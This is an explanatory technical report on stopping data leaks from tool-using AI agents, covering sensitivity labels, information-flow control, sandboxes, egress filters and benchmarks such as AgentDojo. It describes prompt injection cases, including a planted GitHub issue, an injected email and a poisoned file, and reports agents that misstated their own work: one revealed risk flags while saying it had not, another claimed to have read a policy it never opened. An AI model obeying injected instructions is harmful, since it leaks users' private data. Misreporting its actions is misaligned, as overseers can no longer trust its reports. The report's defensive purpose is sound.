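# Sensitivity labels, sandboxes and egress filters against data leakage in tool-using AI agents

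## How a tool-using agent leaks data and where a control can act

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as write, for example by looking up an order, editing a file or sending an email. To be useful in an office, an agent usually needs access to private data and a way to send information to other people, and a system with both can leak. Security engineers use "exfiltration" to mean moving data to someone not entitled to it. An agent can leak data because an attacker arranged it or because the model made a poor choice during routine work.

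Engineers have developed three technical controls against such leaks. Sensitivity labels are tags that record how secret a piece of data is or who may read it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent's code can reach. An egress filter checks what leaves that environment. These controls act at different points in an agent's work, so the leaks each can prevent depend on how that work proceeds.

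### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents share. The user types a request, and the surrounding software sends it to the model with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces text, either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call in a format the software can recognise. The model cannot open a file or send an email itself. The software makes the call or blocks it, then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer.

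The model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one task. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets one agent connect to a mail server, a database and a code host from different suppliers. Each connection can give the agent more data to read, more places to write, or both.

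In the basic loop, the context only grows, so a fact the model needed at step two is still there at step nine, when the model is writing to someone else.

Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to find out why a patient's payment failed and to report the fault to the IT desk. The model outputs a call to fetch the patient's record. The receptionist is allowed to read that record, so the software runs the call, and the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and the last digits of the payment card enter the model's context. The model then outputs a call to create a ticket in the IT queue, with a description of the case. The agent has permission to file tickets, so the software runs this call too. If the description mentions the symptom, everyone who reads the queue will learn it.

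Both permissions were appropriate. The data leaked because the model carried it from one call to the next, and a rule that checks only whether the agent may file tickets would not block that.

### Leaks with an attacker and leaks without one

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The attack can work because language models have no formal way to separate instructions from data, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

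Microsoft's engineering article *Information-flow control* describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. An attacker opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent working for a developer with access to both repositories reads the issue and posts the private information in a public comment. Vetting the tool does not help much against this attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned file into the model's context.

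The same Microsoft article also describes a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another, from Marco, asks about the sales, which he isn't yet authorised to see. An agent that has read both messages may answer Marco's question. Neither message is malicious, so a detector for malicious text would have nothing to flag. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. Defences that work by detecting attacks therefore miss leaks caused by mistakes, which are a good part of the problem.

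### What tests of ordinary work found

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes tested for leaks during routine office work, whereas most earlier research on leaking agents had concentrated on attackers. They wrote six scenarios each, including staff onboarding, refunds, a flight booking and a public help page. Each institute then ran all twelve on its own independently built software, ten times for each of three anonymised models, for a total of 720 runs.

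The agents reached their tools through MCP, mostly on local copies of real services. A fourth model played the user and, under separate instructions, graded the runs. For each task, it read the whole trajectory and answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about correctness and safety, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software). It marked a safety question as not applicable when the agent never reached the risky step, so an agent could not look safe by doing nothing.

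The institutes sorted the failures into five kinds:

- missing that a piece of data is sensitive in itself
- sending data to the wrong audience
- breaking a stated data-handling policy
- collecting or passing on more than the task needs
- opening records or systems outside the task

In one scenario, an agent schedules a meeting with an outside company and sends out a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it uses also show that its own organization is considering suing that company. The agent has to send the summary to everyone but the reminder about the lawsuit only to colleagues.

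No model was both fully correct and fully safe in every run. Depending on the model and the set of scenarios, 16.7% to 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 15.0% to 35.0% of Korea's met both criteria. Scores on individual safety questions were between 80% and 100%, but the stricter combined measure is more informative about leakage because a single wrong disclosure is enough to cause harm.

An agent can complete its task correctly and still break safety rules. In the late-delivery scenario, a pushy customer presses the agent for supplier names and prices. In every one of Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed this task correctly but also broke at least one safety rule. The third model broke none. Agents were generally careful with passwords and keys, but they made mistakes when a user pressed them or when the sensitivity of a fact depended on who would read it.

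An agent's own account turned out to be poor evidence of what it did. One agent handling a refund reasoned that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, listed those flags in its message, and then reported that it had not revealed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round with other models, in which an agent failed to open the data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and followed a policy it had made up.

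The grading behind these percentages looks sound. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of questions in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The test set-up is a bigger source of uncertainty. On Singapore's six scenarios, the best model met the double standard in 58.3% of runs at one institute and 35.0% at the other. The figures are good evidence that leakage in ordinary work is common in such tests, but they are a weak guide to the rate any particular company should expect.

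### Where in a workflow leaks begin

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, tested nine agents on 2,150 business workflows, again with no attacker. They wrote 1,150 of the cases and adapted the other 1,000 from existing tests of tool use. For each case, they made a table showing which tools need each private fact. For example, the clinical record tool needs a symptom, but the payment tool does not. After each run, they compared the table with what the simulated business systems had actually received. Checking only the agent's final answer would have missed many unneeded disclosures.

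Their basic measure is the number of forbidden facts that appeared in tool calls divided by the number that could have appeared. If the clinic's IT ticket needs only the insurance type, the other four facts in the record are forbidden in the ticket, and a description that repeats only the symptom has a leakage rate of one in four.

On the 1,150 purpose-written cases, the agents scored between 92.23 and 97.70 out of 100 for completing the work, and their over-disclosure rates ranged from 16.50% to 28.58%. Hu and colleagues also combine five such rates into an index, where zero is perfect, and the agents scored between 19.19 and 28.04. The two agents with the top completion score, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-plus, both had an index above 27. GPT-5.5 completed nearly as much (96.80) with an index of 20.39, so a high completion score does not require an index as high as theirs.

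Leaks clustered where staff coordinate. Agents put forbidden facts into tickets at 51.43% of opportunities and into handoff notes between teams at 34.79%. The table below shows how often each of four common steps began a leak, and how often it either began one or passed one on.

| Step in the workflow | Coincides with the first leak | Begins or passes on a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Record to ticket | 37.27% | 96.89% |
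| Document to notification | 14.09% | 82.47% |
| Processing to summary | 2.08% | 5.06% |
| Ticket to handoff | 0.00% | 98.00% |

Leaks most often start when a record is turned into a ticket. Turning a ticket into a handoff never started a leak in these runs, but it nearly always passed one on because the ticket was already contaminated. Hu and colleagues describe the middle column in one place as a share of steps of that type and in another as a share of all first leaks, but the order of the rows is the same either way.

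Agents usually leak data through free text. More than 80% of the non-empty message, description and work-note fields contained at least one fact that the receiving tool should not have had. In one software-security example, an agent had to deal with an API key that a developer had accidentally exposed. It copied the key itself into the security case, the result document and the handoff to the engineering team.

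Two features of the benchmark's design push the rates up. The agents never saw the table of permissions and had to infer what each tool needed from its purpose, and the annotators chose the stricter reading of ambiguous cases. An organisation that tells its agents the rules, or gives more staff wider access, might well get lower rates. Hu and colleagues present the benchmark as a controlled audit on invented data and warn against reading its results as real incident rates.

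Among newer models too, agents that complete tasks at similar rates can leak very different amounts of data. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested current agents on 936 harmless tasks. Those built on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 leaked relatively little, while those built on several Gemini models, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often leaked much more at similar rates of task success. The software around the model also affected leakage, with Claude Opus 5 leaking less in the Claude Code agent than in another called OpenClaw. Repeating a task raised the chance of at least one leak, which is a concern for agents that do the same job every day.

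### Three points where a control can act

If the model cannot be relied on to choose what to pass on, a control outside the model must make that choice. In the clinic example, a control can act when the record enters the context, when any code runs, and when the ticket leaves.

When the record comes back, software can label it as readable by clinical staff only. Before the ticket call, a policy engine (software outside the model that allows, blocks or refers a call by fixed rules) can compare that label with the list of people who read the IT queue. The label shows that the model had read the record when it wrote the ticket, but not whether the ticket repeats anything from the record. A check at this stage also works on the call as the model wrote it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) lists what such a check can examine: a file path, a service name and message body,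 or the text of a command. The check cannot observe what the command will do once it runs.

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can do when they run. According to Singh and Srinivasa, it has access to the real location behind a file path, the permissions on each folder and the network address a program tries to reach, so even a harmless-looking command cannot open a file that the sandbox excludes. Anthropic concludes that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. But a sandbox does not record what data means or who may read it. It also does not control requests that a host mediator, a component outside the sandbox, sends on the agent's behalf, so it would not stop the clinic's tickets from leaking that way.

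An egress filter controls what data leaves the agent's environment. The simplest kind checks only the destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. Anthropic learned the limits of this when an outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. The clinic's ticket system would be on the allowlist for the same reason, so the filter would let the symptom through. Filters that inspect the content can do better, but they still need a way to determine which content is private and for whom.

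### How researchers measure attacks

Many researchers report results for leaks through prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending a security code to the attacker. The first version paired each of its 97 user tasks with every injection task in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the added cases are in the workspace setting.

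The benchmark mainly measures task success and attack success. Task success, which AgentDojo calls utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Attack success is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks both by inspecting the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account after the run, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task under attack as a success only if the attack had no side effects, whereas *SecOPD* counts the user's task and the attacker's separately, so one run can succeed at both.

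The two measures need to be read together because an agent that fails at most tasks will also fail at the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models often resisted attacks for this reason. A low attack success rate can also mislead because many evaluations use fixed attack texts. *AutoDojo* (2026) instead adapted its injections to each agent and defence, knowing only whether the last attempt had worked, and raised attack success against many defences that had looked strong. Defences held up best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do.

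AgentDojo's attacks also include goals unrelated to private data, such as draining a bank account, so its attack success rate covers more than leaks. It also misses leaks that happen without an attack, such as when an agent passes facts to the wrong colleague.

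## How tool outputs get their sensitivity labels

The software around the model attaches a sensitivity label to data when it arrives from a tool. For example, a patient's record has to be labeled private before software can keep the patient's symptom out of the clinic's IT queue. The software then carries the labels along as the agent combines data, and checks them before the agent acts. This method is called information-flow control.

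### What a label contains

A label usually has two independent parts: confidentiality (who may read the data) and integrity (whether the data comes from a trusted source). *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to a command shell for agents, describes the standard forms of both.

The simplest confidentiality scale has two levels, public and secret. A finer scale labels data with the set of people who may read it. The clinic record's label, for example, might be {receptionist, nurse, doctor}. Removing a reader makes a label stricter. An organisation with *n* users has 2ⁿ possible labels.

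A label needs to list the permitted readers when data must be kept from some colleagues but not others. In Microsoft's sales preview example, Alex, Priya and Marco all work together, so a system can't tell from the label "secret" whether Marco may see the figures, but it can from the reader list {Alex, Priya}. Two levels are enough when the only concern is whether private data becomes public. Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, adds a third level above "private" for personal details and credentials.

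Integrity has two values, trusted and untrusted. A patient's message to the clinic is secret but untrusted, since the clinic doesn't control what the patient writes. A published price list is public but trusted. Integrity labels help prevent leaks because untrusted text may contain a prompt injection. Software can also use them to keep such text away from the agent. For example, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that shows an agent only content above a chosen integrity level.

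### Labels from the tool's server

The server behind a tool is often best placed to label the tool's data. GitHub's server, for example, can check whether a repository is private. In the scheme Microsoft described in June 2026, the server puts the label in a field called `_meta`, which MCP provides for extra information about a message. The agent's software uses the same field to attach labels to its next tool call. Software that doesn't support the labels can still use the tool.

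A label can cover a whole message or a single part of it. Microsoft identifies the parts with JSONPath, a standard notation for locations in structured data. In its example, a call that posts a message to a Teams channel has the label "untrusted, public", but the message text has its own label, "trusted", with a list of two permitted readers. Parts without a label take the label of whatever contains them, so a server needs to label only the exceptions.

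GitHub's server labels each result as a whole. According to Microsoft, it labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". According to GitHub's own documentation on pkg.go.dev, however, issue text is untrusted even in a private repository, because an attacker might control it. The table shows some of the documentation's rules.

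| Tool result | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| File from a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| File from a private repository | Private | Trusted |
| Issues from a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| Issues from a private repository | Private | Untrusted |
| Releases from a public repository, including a draft | Private | Trusted |
| Security alerts from any repository | Private | Untrusted |
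| List of collaborators on any repository | Private | Trusted |

The last three rows show why a repository's visibility isn't enough to determine a label. Even in a public repository, only people who can change it can see draft releases, and a security alert may contain a password that someone exposed by accident. GitHub's developers had to work through such cases one by one. The version of 18 May 2026, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), has four labelling rules, and the later version has 17.

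GitHub's "private" label does not list who can read the repository. When the agent tries to send the data somewhere, software on the agent's side looks up the readers on GitHub. This keeps the label short and bases the check on the repository's current membership.

### Labels from a gateway

If a server doesn't supply labels, a gateway can add them. A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and passes messages in both directions. Microsoft has released one as open-source software. Someone has to provide three things for each tool:

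1. an output schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields in the tool's results
2. a Python function that works out the labels on a result from the labels on the call's arguments
3. a policy that determines when the call may go ahead, either written for the tool or chosen from a built-in set

Tool developers often don't supply even the schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found one for only 234 of 1,856 MCP tools, or about 13%. Writing the function takes more judgement, because it requires knowing what data the tool can return.

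*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), describes SAMOS, a gateway that needs less configuration because it labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. Each tool gets a "high" or "low" label for the confidentiality of what it reads, and another for the places it writes to. Optional annotations list the network addresses, folders and programs a tool may use. The tool's developer provides these labels, and the organisation that deploys the agent can change them. The gateway also keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call.

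Ntousakis tested SAMOS on the GitHub attack from the previous section, in which a public issue contains instructions to copy private information. Reading the issue sets the session's level to low. When the agent then tries to open a private repository, SAMOS blocks it. Microsoft's system would allow the agent to read the repository but block the later public post.

The thesis reports only this case study, with no attack success rates and no measure of how much ordinary work SAMOS interrupts. Labelling by tool is awkward even here, because the GitHub tool that reads files can open both public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is always correct. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to return a label with each file, or replacing it with separate tools for public and private files. The first change would solve the problem, but it would bring back the labelling of individual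 data that SAMOS was meant to avoid.

### Labels inferred from a tool's declared properties

MCP already lets a server specify whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool is "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside sources or people. Microsoft suggests inferring labels from such information, so that nobody has to write a labelling function for each tool. Software can label the results of open-world tools "untrusted" and the results of tools that require a login "private". It can also treat a result as if it contained everything in the call, so that a tool can't remove a restriction by returning the same data.

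This method is rough because none of the four properties is about confidentiality. A login requirement is a poor indicator of whether data is confidential, since a tool may require a login to read a public forum, while one that reads private files on the user's own computer may not.

Many servers also leave the properties out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% declared none of them. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four properties on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools declared none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled servers that users install on their own machines and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools declared none. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 declared properties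 for all of their tools and 122 for none.

A missing property does less damage than a false one because MCP, by default, treats an undescribed tool as open-world and possibly destructive. Software that follows these defaults will label the tool's results "untrusted". But a server can be set up to declare false properties, as Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's official blog, warns. The standard therefore requires clients to distrust these declarations unless they trust the server.

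In March 2026, the blog listed five proposals for new annotations, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) would make tags for confidentiality and trust compulsory, and would let a server answer "unsure", which could prompt the software to ask the user. Compulsory tags would address omissions, but a server could still give false answers, so the paper also suggests that companies use only trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels.

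### Labels from a register of sensitive records

An organisation can also list its sensitive records in a register before the agent starts work. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built such a system, FlowSeal, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Each entry in the register contains the record's owner, category, text and permitted recipients. The owner can enter these details by hand, or software can take them from contact lists and existing access permissions.

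Whenever the agent reads an email or document, FlowSeal searches the text for registered records and notes which ones it finds. A diagnosis therefore gets the same protection in an email as in a medical file. Before the agent sends anything to a recipient the owner hasn't approved, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the records the agent has read.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal on 105 scenarios, three times each. The attackers tried to obtain private facts through what looked like normal collaboration, such as asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, rather than through prompt injection. In this attack, the agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items with a defence that relied on detailed instructions to the model, and 0.5% with FlowSeal. The agent also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal. With the best instruction-based defence, it completed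 75.9% but leaked 31.8% of the sensitive items in the same attack.

In a smaller test of a different attack on live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% with another defence and zero with FlowSeal. This test counted a leak only if the sensitive fact appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

The harmless tasks required no sensitive information, so they make FlowSeal look more convenient than it is. Shim and colleagues also tested legitimate requests for private records whose owners would agree to share them if asked. Only 32.7% of the records reached the recipient under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences tested. One reason was that FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often.

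The register also needs the second model to produce these results. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, leakage was 1.3% but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they allowed every such message, the agent leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items. The labels identified which records needed protection, but the system still needed a way to tell whether a particular message revealed them. Neither the register nor the second model protects a record that nobody has registered.

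### When a label is missing or wrong

Information-flow control can guarantee only that software follows the labels, not that the labels are correct. If a tool labels a private record "public", a later check will let it through. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and several earlier systems it builds on assume that the tools are trustworthy.

A missing label can have the same effect, depending on the default. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework says the software treats unlabelled tool results as "untrusted" and "public", and describes this as failing closed. The default does fail closed for integrity, but not for confidentiality, where "public" is the least restrictive value. If the clinic's developer forgot to label the patient-record tool, a rule against sending private data would not apply to the patient's symptom. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from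 hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature in May, gives an even looser default of "trusted" and "public". Developers can set a stricter default.

The documentation also describes a fallback in which an unlabelled result takes its label from the tool's inputs. This works for a tool that summarises text, since a summary of a private document will be private too, but it fails for a lookup, where a harmless appointment number can retrieve a confidential record.

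*APPA* (2026) offers a safer way to handle incomplete labels. Its checks are conservative, so an action that passes with some labels missing would also pass with complete labels. The checks will probably block more actions until developers finish the labelling.

A wrong integrity label can also cause a leak. If everything the agent has seen so far is trusted, Microsoft's sample policy for Teams lets it send a message without checking who can read it. Suppose an issue in a private repository contains an attacker's text. Under the labels in Microsoft's article, that issue would be trusted, so the policy would not stop the agent from following an injected instruction to send private data to the channel. Under the rules in GitHub's documentation, the issue would be untrusted, so the policy would check the channel's members first.

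Overly strict labels get in the way of useful work, although they don't leak data themselves. If the clinic marks insurance details as readable only by doctors, the agent can't include them in a ticket about a failed payment, even though the IT desk needs them. The software then has to block the ticket or ask a person to approve it. Microsoft warns that frequent approval requests make people less vigilant, so overly strict labels may eventually weaken protection against leaks.

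### One label for a mixed result

Even a carefully chosen label can be too strict for parts of a result. If an agent searches issues across ten GitHub repositories and one of them is private, GitHub's server labels the entire result "private", so the agent can't freely quote the public issues either.

GitHub's documentation gives a reason for this choice. The server returns the result as one block of text, and once that block is in the model's context, the model can copy any part of it into any later message. If the public issues kept a "public" label, the software might release a message that also contained information from the private issue. According to the documentation, separate labels would help only if the software could split the result and control where each part goes.

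Agent Framework does label items separately, and it can hide some of them from the main model while showing it the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists an open challenge in choosing which parts of the context to label and track separately, because a model reads its context as a single stream that may mix several sources. In the clinic, separate labels on the insurance type and the symptom would let software pass the insurance type to the IT desk, as long as the model writing the ticket had never seen the symptom.

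## How labels follow data through the agent's context

A tool result can arrive with a label, but the software has to work out a label for text the model writes, using the labels on what the model has read.

### The rule for combining labels

A system must be able to compare labels before it can combine them. Costa and colleagues write ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ when label ℓ₂ is at least as strict as ℓ₁. For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret, and for integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because untrusted data needs more restrictions. Some pairs of labels have no order. For example, neither of the reader lists {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco} is stricter, because each includes a reader the other leaves out.

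Even for such a pair, there is a label that is at least as strict as both and no stricter than it has to be. This is their least upper bound, or join, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. An ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join (and a matching greatest lower bound, which this method doesn't need) is called a lattice. The rule for carrying labels along is that derived data takes the join of its sources:

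label(result) = label(source 1) ⊔ label(source 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(source *n*)

On the two-level scale, the result is secret if any source is secret. With reader lists, the join is the intersection of the lists, because only someone who may read every source may read the result. Integrity labels can also be lists of the people who could have written the data, and their join is the union.

A system combines the confidentiality and integrity parts of labels separately. If an agent reads a secret but trusted file and a public but untrusted web page, its next output is labeled both secret and untrusted, although neither source was both. This is the dangerous combination, because the model's context now contains secret data and may also contain an attacker's instructions.

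Microsoft applies the rule to Alex's inbox. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email with the sales preview, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's email asking about sales. After the agent has read both, any reply it writes is labeled {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco, her email's label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have answered him.

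The rule applies regardless of the reply's content. A message telling Marco only that Alex will call him tomorrow also gets the label {Alex}. So does a thank-you note to Priya, because she isn't allowed to read Marco's email.

### Why one label covers the whole context

In ordinary software, a tracking tool can follow each value through the program's code. If a program adds two prices and never touches the customer's name, the total doesn't need the name's label. But in a language model, the links between input, internal processing and tool calls are implicit and can't be observed directly, as Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RTBAS*. Any word in the context may have influenced any word of the output, if only slightly. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only option at present is to assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

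The software therefore keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far. In the basic agent that Costa and colleagues describe, this label starts as "trusted, public" because they assume that the user's request and the developer's instructions are both trusted and public. Each tool call the model writes inherits the context label. The call's result gets the join of that label and the labels on whatever the tool read, and the software then joins the result's label into the context label. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental feature that keeps a context label this way.

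A join is never less strict than its parts, so the context label can stay the same or get stricter, but it can't relax. The result is label creep. Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks an agent to get things ready for tomorrow:

| Step | What the agent does | Who may read the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the published opening hours | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 | Reads a patient's record | Receptionist, nurse, doctor | Receptionist, nurse, doctor |
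| 3 | Reads the manager's note on staffing | Receptionist, nurse, manager | Receptionist, nurse |
| 4 | Writes a notice of opening hours for the website | – | Receptionist, nurse |

The notice repeats only what the agent read at step 1, but its label allows only the receptionist and the nurse to read it. A rule that checks the label will stop the agent from publishing it. The rule would have allowed the same notice if the agent had written it straight after step 1. By step 4 the agent can't even message the doctor about the doctor's own patient, because the doctor isn't allowed to read the staffing note.

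Dividing the work among several agents, each with its own context and label, can limit label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much this helps, using a simulation without a language model. They generated thousands of random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as returning sensitive data, and spread the calls over agents that could pass information to one another. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that either returned sensitive data or ran in a context already labeled sensitive.

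The loss was smallest when agents that needed each other's results could exchange them directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator made the loss about 5 percentage points higher than with direct exchange, because the coordinator picked up labels and passed them on. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents and using more agents each reduced the loss. But in the most closely connected arrangements, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

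No arrangement removed the loss, because an agent that needs a sensitive result must also take on that result's label. The simulation counted calls made under a strict label. A real system would still allow many of those calls, so the count measures how far labels spread rather than how many tasks fail.

### Hiding data from the planning model

The context label gets stricter when the model reads data with a stricter label, so the software can prevent this by not showing the model that data. Costa and colleagues built the agent FIDES on this idea. When a tool returns a result, the software can store it in a variable and show only the variable's name to the planning model, which chooses the next step. The model can put that name in a later tool call, and the software replaces it with the stored result just before making the call.

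Suppose a user asks an agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planning model requests the emails, receives the name of a variable that holds them, and passes that name to the Slack tool. The model never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one can't affect which tool the model calls or who gets the message. The message keeps the emails' label, so the software can still check whether the colleague may read them.

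FIDES compares the label on each part of a result with the current context label. It puts only the parts with stricter labels into variables and passes the rest to the model. For example, the model might receive an email's date and sender, with a variable name in place of the body.

Most tasks require more than copying text from one tool to another. A model has to read the emails to summarise them, for example, so FIDES has a second, quarantined model with no tools. The planning model sends it a question and the name of a variable. The answer goes into a new variable with the joined labels of the context and everything the quarantined model read. A hidden instruction can still spoil the answer, for instance by making the summary blank, but it can't make the quarantined model send anything. Engineers call this the dual-LLM pattern.

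*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the pattern by letting the reading model use tools as well. After that model reads untrusted data, its label limits which tools it can call. The planning model receives a labelled answer, and reading the contents makes the planning model's own label stricter.

Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on the content of the data. If the task is to create a calendar event when an email contains a meeting request, the agent has to check for one. In FIDES, the planning model may inspect a variable, which adds its content to the context and makes the context label stricter. It can also query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and inspect only that answer.

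Costa and colleagues add a data type to each label to make use of such short answers. A rule can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text, since a single bit is too small to hold an attacker's instruction. This reasoning doesn't extend to confidentiality, because one bit can be the whole secret, such as whether a patient has a particular disease.

Microsoft's Agent Framework gives the planning model the same choice between querying the quarantined model and revealing the content. A planner can choose better if it knows the consequences. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, an agent called PRUDENTIA learns each tool's rules from the tool's description and tracks its own context label. It is designed to make a plan before it opens a variable. In the clinic, such an agent could publish the opening hours before opening the patient's record.

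### Fixing the plan before reading any results

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, keeps the planning model from reading any tool results. As *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes it, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool has run. Ordinary software then runs the program, and a quarantined model reads any untrusted text that the program needs to interpret. Neither the text nor the quarantined model can change the program.

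Each value in CaMeL carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, instead of a single lattice label, and each tool has its own policy on which values it accepts. Girrens and Wang consider these policies more expressive than a comparison of labels, but the protection depends on every policy being written correctly.

The two designs differ in how they handle a task such as paying the bill in an attached file. If the planning model in FIDES opens the file, the context becomes untrusted, and a strict rule will block the payment. CaMeL can decide in advance to read the file, extract the amount and account number, and pay, and nothing in the file can add a step to that plan. An attacker who wrote the file can still choose the account number, so the payment tool's policy has to catch that.

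FIDES works better than a fixed program when the steps can't be known in advance, such as when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list. Its planning model can read the list, take on the stricter label, and continue with the tools that label still permits. A fixed program can include branches for cases the model foresaw, but it can't add new steps based on the list's contents.

Researchers disagree about how reliably CaMeL enforces its labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that CaMeL relies on the model to respect them, and so gives weaker assurance than FIDES. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an interpreter outside the model that enforces the policies. That description fits better with Girrens and Wang's account, in which the planning model finishes its work before the tools return any values.

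### What hiding data achieves in tests

Costa and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o and repeated everything five times. They attacked the agents with prompt injections whose author knew which tools were available.

The researchers counted 152 successful injections without any defence. When they switched off the rules that check labels before a call, FIDES still allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening an untrusted variable and continuing. With the rules on, no injections succeeded against either FIDES or a basic agent that had a context label but no variables.

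The zero means that no attack broke the rules. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers ruled them out after inspecting the runs by hand. Across all the agents, they dismissed three kinds of case: attacks that the software had blocked, actions that the rules permitted, and wording changes that revealed nothing confidential. The labels were also about as good as labels can be, since the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark targeted it.

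The table shows what each design cost in completed tasks when no attack was under way.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Context label and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables and rules, no quarantined model | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES (variables, quarantined model and rules) | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

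Label creep explains why the agent with only a context label did so badly in the office, bank and Slack settings. Travel was an exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data gets out. On average, FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the agent with only a context label, and 16 points higher with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. In travel, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at working with variables.

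Some of the remaining failures occur because the rules work as intended. Many bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behavior a prompt injection exploits. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent made its context untrusted by fetching a list of channels it didn't need.

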